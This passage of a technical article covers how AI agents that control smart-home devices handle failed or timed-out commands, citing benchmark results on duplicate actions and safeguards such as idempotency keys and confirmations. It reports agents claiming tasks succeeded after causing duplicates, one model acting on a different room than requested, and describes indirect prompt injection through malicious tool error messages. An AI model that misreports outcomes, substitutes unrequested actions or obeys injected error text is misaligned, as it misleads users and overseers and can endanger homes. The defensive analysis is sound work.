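|---|---|---|---|
| Set the level to 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Step the level up by 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Raise the setpoint by 2°C | 19°C | 21°C | 23°C |
| Toggle | Off | On | Off |

Devices often offer both commands that set a specific state and commands that toggle it. For example, the on/off cluster described in Z-Wave.Me's *Z-Way Manual* has one function that sends On or Off and another that sends Toggle.

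The type of web request doesn't show whether a command is safe to repeat. An Internet-Draft from the IETF, the body that maintains the web's protocols, lists GET, PUT and DELETE as idempotent and POST as not. SmartThings uses POST for every command, including `setLevel(50)`, which is safe to repeat. An older version of the HTTP standard, which Nottingham quotes in a draft about retries, forbids software from automatically resending a POST unless it has some way of knowing that the repeat is harmless. For device commands, the wrapper's developer has to provide that information, for instance by listing the commands that set a fixed value.

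The wrapper can also turn a relative request into an absolute one. If a user asks for two degrees more and the setpoint is 19°C, the wrapper can send 21°C. It must reuse that number in any retry. If it instead reads the setpoint again after a timeout, and the first command had worked, it will add two to 21°C and send 23°C.

Even an idempotent command can do harm if it arrives late. Suppose an agent unlocks the front door for a visitor, gets a timeout and sends the command again. If the second command is delayed until someone has locked the door behind the visitor, it will unlock the door again.

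### When the reply gets lost

Suppose a lamp is off, the user asks the agent to turn it on, and the agent sends Toggle. The wrapper gets no reply in time and returns "timeout" to the model. The table shows what happens if the agent sends the command again, and what would happen to a thermostat at 19°C that should go up by two degrees.

| What happened to the first command | Lamp after the retry | Thermostat after the retry |
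|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | On | 21°C |
| The device carried it out, but the reply got lost | Off | 23°C |
| It arrives after the retry | Off | 23°C |

The agent receives the same timeout in all three cases. In the last two, the retry may return a success message, and the agent will then tell the user that the lamp is on.

Reading the state before retrying distinguishes the first two cases, because the lamp is off in one and on in the other. It doesn't reveal a command that has been accepted but not yet carried out. Such delays could well happen in a home, where platforms may accept a command before acting on it.

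Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents cause duplicates in such cases. The test used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, but no household devices. Nine models worked on tasks such as charging customers for an invoice, with instructions to perform every action exactly once. The simulator made a chosen call fail and recorded every action that took effect, so an accidental second charge counted even if the agent later refunded it.

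The table shows how often an action happened twice. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

| What happened | What the agent saw | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action took effect, but the server reported an error | HTTP 500 | 8% | 47% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
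| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The stronger models did well in the first row because they usually checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. This failed when the request was delayed, because they checked too early, found nothing and resent it. GPT-6 Astra did best on delayed requests but still caused duplicates in 25% of cases.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request caused a duplicate. Nearly all were using a service whose records lag, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. But the lag starts only when the action takes effect, and the agents had no way of knowing when that would be.

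Li also proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within time *T* when a request is lost, which it can do only by resending. Now suppose the request is delayed by *δ* instead, and a change takes *λ* to appear in the records. If *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, every check before the retry gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it and the action happens twice. The proof covers actions that aren't idempotent, on services that can't recognise a repeated request.

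The stronger models duplicated 13% of actions on a service where they couldn't look up the result, compared with 28% to 31% where they could. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A user who asked for a warmer bedroom would likewise be told that the request had succeeded, and would find out about the extra two degrees later.

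### Safeguards against duplicates

When a wrapper program automatically resent requests after timeouts and server errors, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The wrapper had already caused the duplicate before the model saw any error. Retrying only after codes 429 and 503, which in this test meant that the server had not carried out the request, did not cause this harm. A wrapper therefore shouldn't handle a timeout the same way as a rate limit (429).

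Another safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request. The server carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result if the key arrives again. Li used four models to compare keys with waiting when requests were delayed. The waiting program held back a retry for a set time after the original request, plus any known lag in the records, and then checked the records.

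| Safeguard | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time per run, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every action accepts a key | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
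| The program also attaches keys itself | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works very well if the longest possible delay is short and known. Otherwise, keys work better and take less time. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

The SmartThings lamp command has no field for an idempotency key, but home devices need one less often than billing systems do because most device commands can set a fixed state. Repeating such a command is harmless unless something else has changed the device in between. A developer could hide Toggle and the step commands from the model. That leaves actions with no fixed-state version, such as dispensing a portion from a pet feeder or pressing the single button on a garage door. The wrapper shouldn't repeat those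 after a timeout without asking.

A safeguard's messages can also backfire. One of Li's programs sent the model a message that the outcome of a request was unknown and that the program would check before allowing an identical retry. That check couldn't detect delayed requests either. With this program, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often and retried more, and its rate of duplicates on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

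Woo and colleagues' retry advice carries a similar risk. After a temporary failure, their software adds a note to the error message that the same call should now succeed. They tested this only with read-only tools and benchmark tools, and didn't measure side effects. They recommend giving the advice only for calls known to be safe to repeat, but their software can't yet identify those calls.

### Repairs that the API accepts but the user didn't want

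An agent that retries until the API stops returning errors can end up with a request that the API accepts but the user didn't want. In SimuHome, a user asked for the kitchen to be warmed with a heat pump, but the kitchen didn't have one. GPT-4.1 ran the heat pump in the living room instead, so the kitchen stayed cold and the user had to correct the living room's settings too. Seo and colleagues classify this as a failure to respond properly to a problem that the model had detected.

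Models are better at declining impossible requests when the request is specific. When an explicit device command was impossible, GPT-5.1 correctly explained the problem in 92% of episodes and GPT-4.1 in 88%. When the impossible request was phrased as a vague complaint, those rates were 50% and 44%, and the best of the 18 models reached 56%. A vague complaint leaves the agent more freedom to choose a device, which probably makes a substitute seem more acceptable.

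Training can help somewhat. Seo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1. Its score rose from 66% to 88% on impossible questions about the home, from 68% to 74% on impossible explicit commands, and only from 30% to 32% on impossible vague complaints.

An agent should ask before making a repair that changes the user's request, such as switching to a different room. It can correct a command name or number format without asking, because the request stays the same.

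| Failed request | Possible repair | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| `setBrightness(50)` | `setLevel(50)` on the same lamp | Send it |
| The text `"50"` | The number 50 | Send it |
| Air conditioner at 35°C, maximum 30 | 30°C | Ask, or set it and tell the user |
| Heat pump in a kitchen without one | Heat pump in the living room | Stop, and explain that the kitchen has none |
| Front door lock that doesn't respond | Unlocking the back door | Stop and report the fault |

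The wrapper can enforce much of this by recording the device and room from the first request and blocking any retry that changes either unless the user agrees. This wouldn't have stopped GPT-4.1 if its first command already went to the living room, so the agent also has to compare the room it chose with the one the user named.

Asking the user too often is annoying, so Rivkin and colleagues discouraged it in SAGE's prompt. IoTGPT, by Yu and colleagues, compromises by preparing all the commands for a request, marking uncertain values, and showing everything to the user in a single review before sending anything. Even one review is probably too many for "dim the lamp", but it makes sense for a bedtime routine that changes five devices.

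### Error text from an untrusted source

When a wrapper copies error text into the prompt, whoever wrote that text can give the model instructions. The text may come from a device maker, a vendor's cloud service or the operator of a third-party MCP server, any of which could be malicious or have had its system taken over by an attacker. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the tool's reply as parts of the same text, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the reply only as information.

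*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes attacks in which a malicious tool returns a false error. In the published example, the agent looks up an article, the tool returns a message saying that the lookup failed and that an unrelated action is required first, and the agent carries out that action. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) covers API providers who plant instructions in any kind of tool reply. Neither paper deals with household devices, but an attacker would gain more from an agent that can unlock a door or turn off an alarm than from one that can only dim lamps.

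Error messages suit this attack because agents are supposed to act on them. Legitimate messages also contain instructions. Xu and Wu surveyed 150 widely used MCP servers and found that 949 of 3,001 error messages included instructions for what the caller should do next. A wrapper therefore can't treat every instruction in an error as a sign of an attack.

A filter could remove the instructions from error messages. Xu and Wu had a small model, GPT-6 Luna, delete every sentence that told the caller what to do next and keep those about what had gone wrong. They meant this to fix unhelpful advice, not to serve as a defence. When a login had expired, the filter fully undid the harm from advice to run a terminal command. Filtering all 949 messages from the survey cost nine US cents.

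This would be only a partial defence, because the filtering model has to read the hostile text too, and an attacker could disguise an instruction as a description of the fault. The filter also deletes good advice. When a session lacked a permission, agents recovered in 53% of cases if the error named the login tool, and in none if the error gave only the cause.

Moving error text to a more prominent place may increase the danger. Woo and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit one of their methods, in which the wrapper repeats the error in a user message, because models give user messages more authority than tool results. They didn't test this. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) goes further by putting error text in a system message, which normally carries the developer's own instructions. Its program sorts errors into six types, picks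 prepared advice for the type, inserts details such as the original error message, and adds the result just before the model's next turn. System messages don't always have the most influence in practice, since reminders placed there worked less well in the project's early experiments.

It would be safer to keep the wrapper's text separate from the server's. The wrapper could put a fixed sentence of its own, such as "The last command used a name this lamp doesn't have", in the prominent position and leave the server's words in the tool result. It could also write the whole message itself, taking only the error code and the faulty field from the server's reply and the valid command names from its own trusted copy of the device's definition. This might omit the explanation of an unusual error, so the developer would need to log the original reply.

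### What a detailed error gives away

Detailed error messages help a model correct its request, but they can also help an intruder. The US standards agency NIST addresses this conflict in control SI-11 of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The control requires messages to give people what they need to correct an error without revealing anything an attacker could exploit, and it restricts who may see them. It lists implementation details and stack traces, which show the program's internal steps before an error, as examples of exploitable information. A US application security rule, reproduced by STIGViewer (2024), explains that errors can reveal a system's operational state and components.

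Under this standard, a list of valid lamp commands is nearly harmless, because SmartThings publishes the names anyway. A list of the home's rooms and devices is more sensitive, and so is a message that the alarm is offline. A stranger can also work out which devices the home has if the server answers "no such device" for some names and "permission denied" for others.

An outsider might see error text by calling the API directly, by talking to the agent as a guest in the house, or by getting hold of its logs. If the model runs in the cloud, its provider receives the text as well. The wrapper can send different versions to different readers:

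| Reader | Message |
|---|---|
| Caller who hasn't logged in | "Request denied." |
| The model, working for a logged-in user | "This lamp has no command `setBrightness`. Valid: `setLevel`, 0 to 100." |
| Developer, in a protected log | The full reply and stack trace, without passwords or access tokens |

The middle version omits almost nothing the model could use, with stack traces the main exception. An agent that writes and tests its own code, as SAGE's does for monitoring devices, may need to know which line failed. The wrapper can give the agent the trace lines about its own program and leave out those about the server.

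### Caps, confirmations and trial runs

A limit on attempts stops an endless loop but doesn't limit the effect of each attempt. One extra Toggle can switch a lamp off again. With a cap of ten, an agent could raise a thermostat from 19°C to 39°C in steps of two degrees, if the device allowed it. The wrapper should count repeats of each command separately and allow none for commands that aren't idempotent, unless it has confirmed that the first attempt had no effect.

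For locks, garage doors, alarms, ovens and large changes in heating, the wrapper can require the user's confirmation before sending a request. This check has to be in ordinary code, because text that misleads the model could also cause it to skip a confirmation. The wrapper should generate the question from the request, for example "Unlock the back door?", not from the model's description of what it is doing. If an earlier attempt timed out, the question should mention that that attempt may have worked.

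Confirmation depends on someone being available and paying attention. People who approve ten harmless requests a day may approve the eleventh without reading it. A request at five in the morning may go unanswered, so the developer has to choose what happens when nobody responds. Leaving a door locked is usually safe, but leaving the heating off in freezing weather may not be.

A trial run on simulated devices, like IoTGPT's, catches commands that the platform would reject, before they reach the home. If the simulation includes the whole house, it can also show that a plan heats the living room and leaves the kitchen cold, but it will flag this as a mistake only if someone has specified the kitchen as the goal. It also won't show that the real thermostat's reply will be lost, unless its developers simulate lost and delayed replies.

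An agent stopped by these checks may still misreport the outcome, as Li's agents and Woo and colleagues' coding agent did. The wrapper can reduce this risk by keeping its own record of each command as confirmed, rejected or unknown, and showing that record to the user alongside the model's answer.
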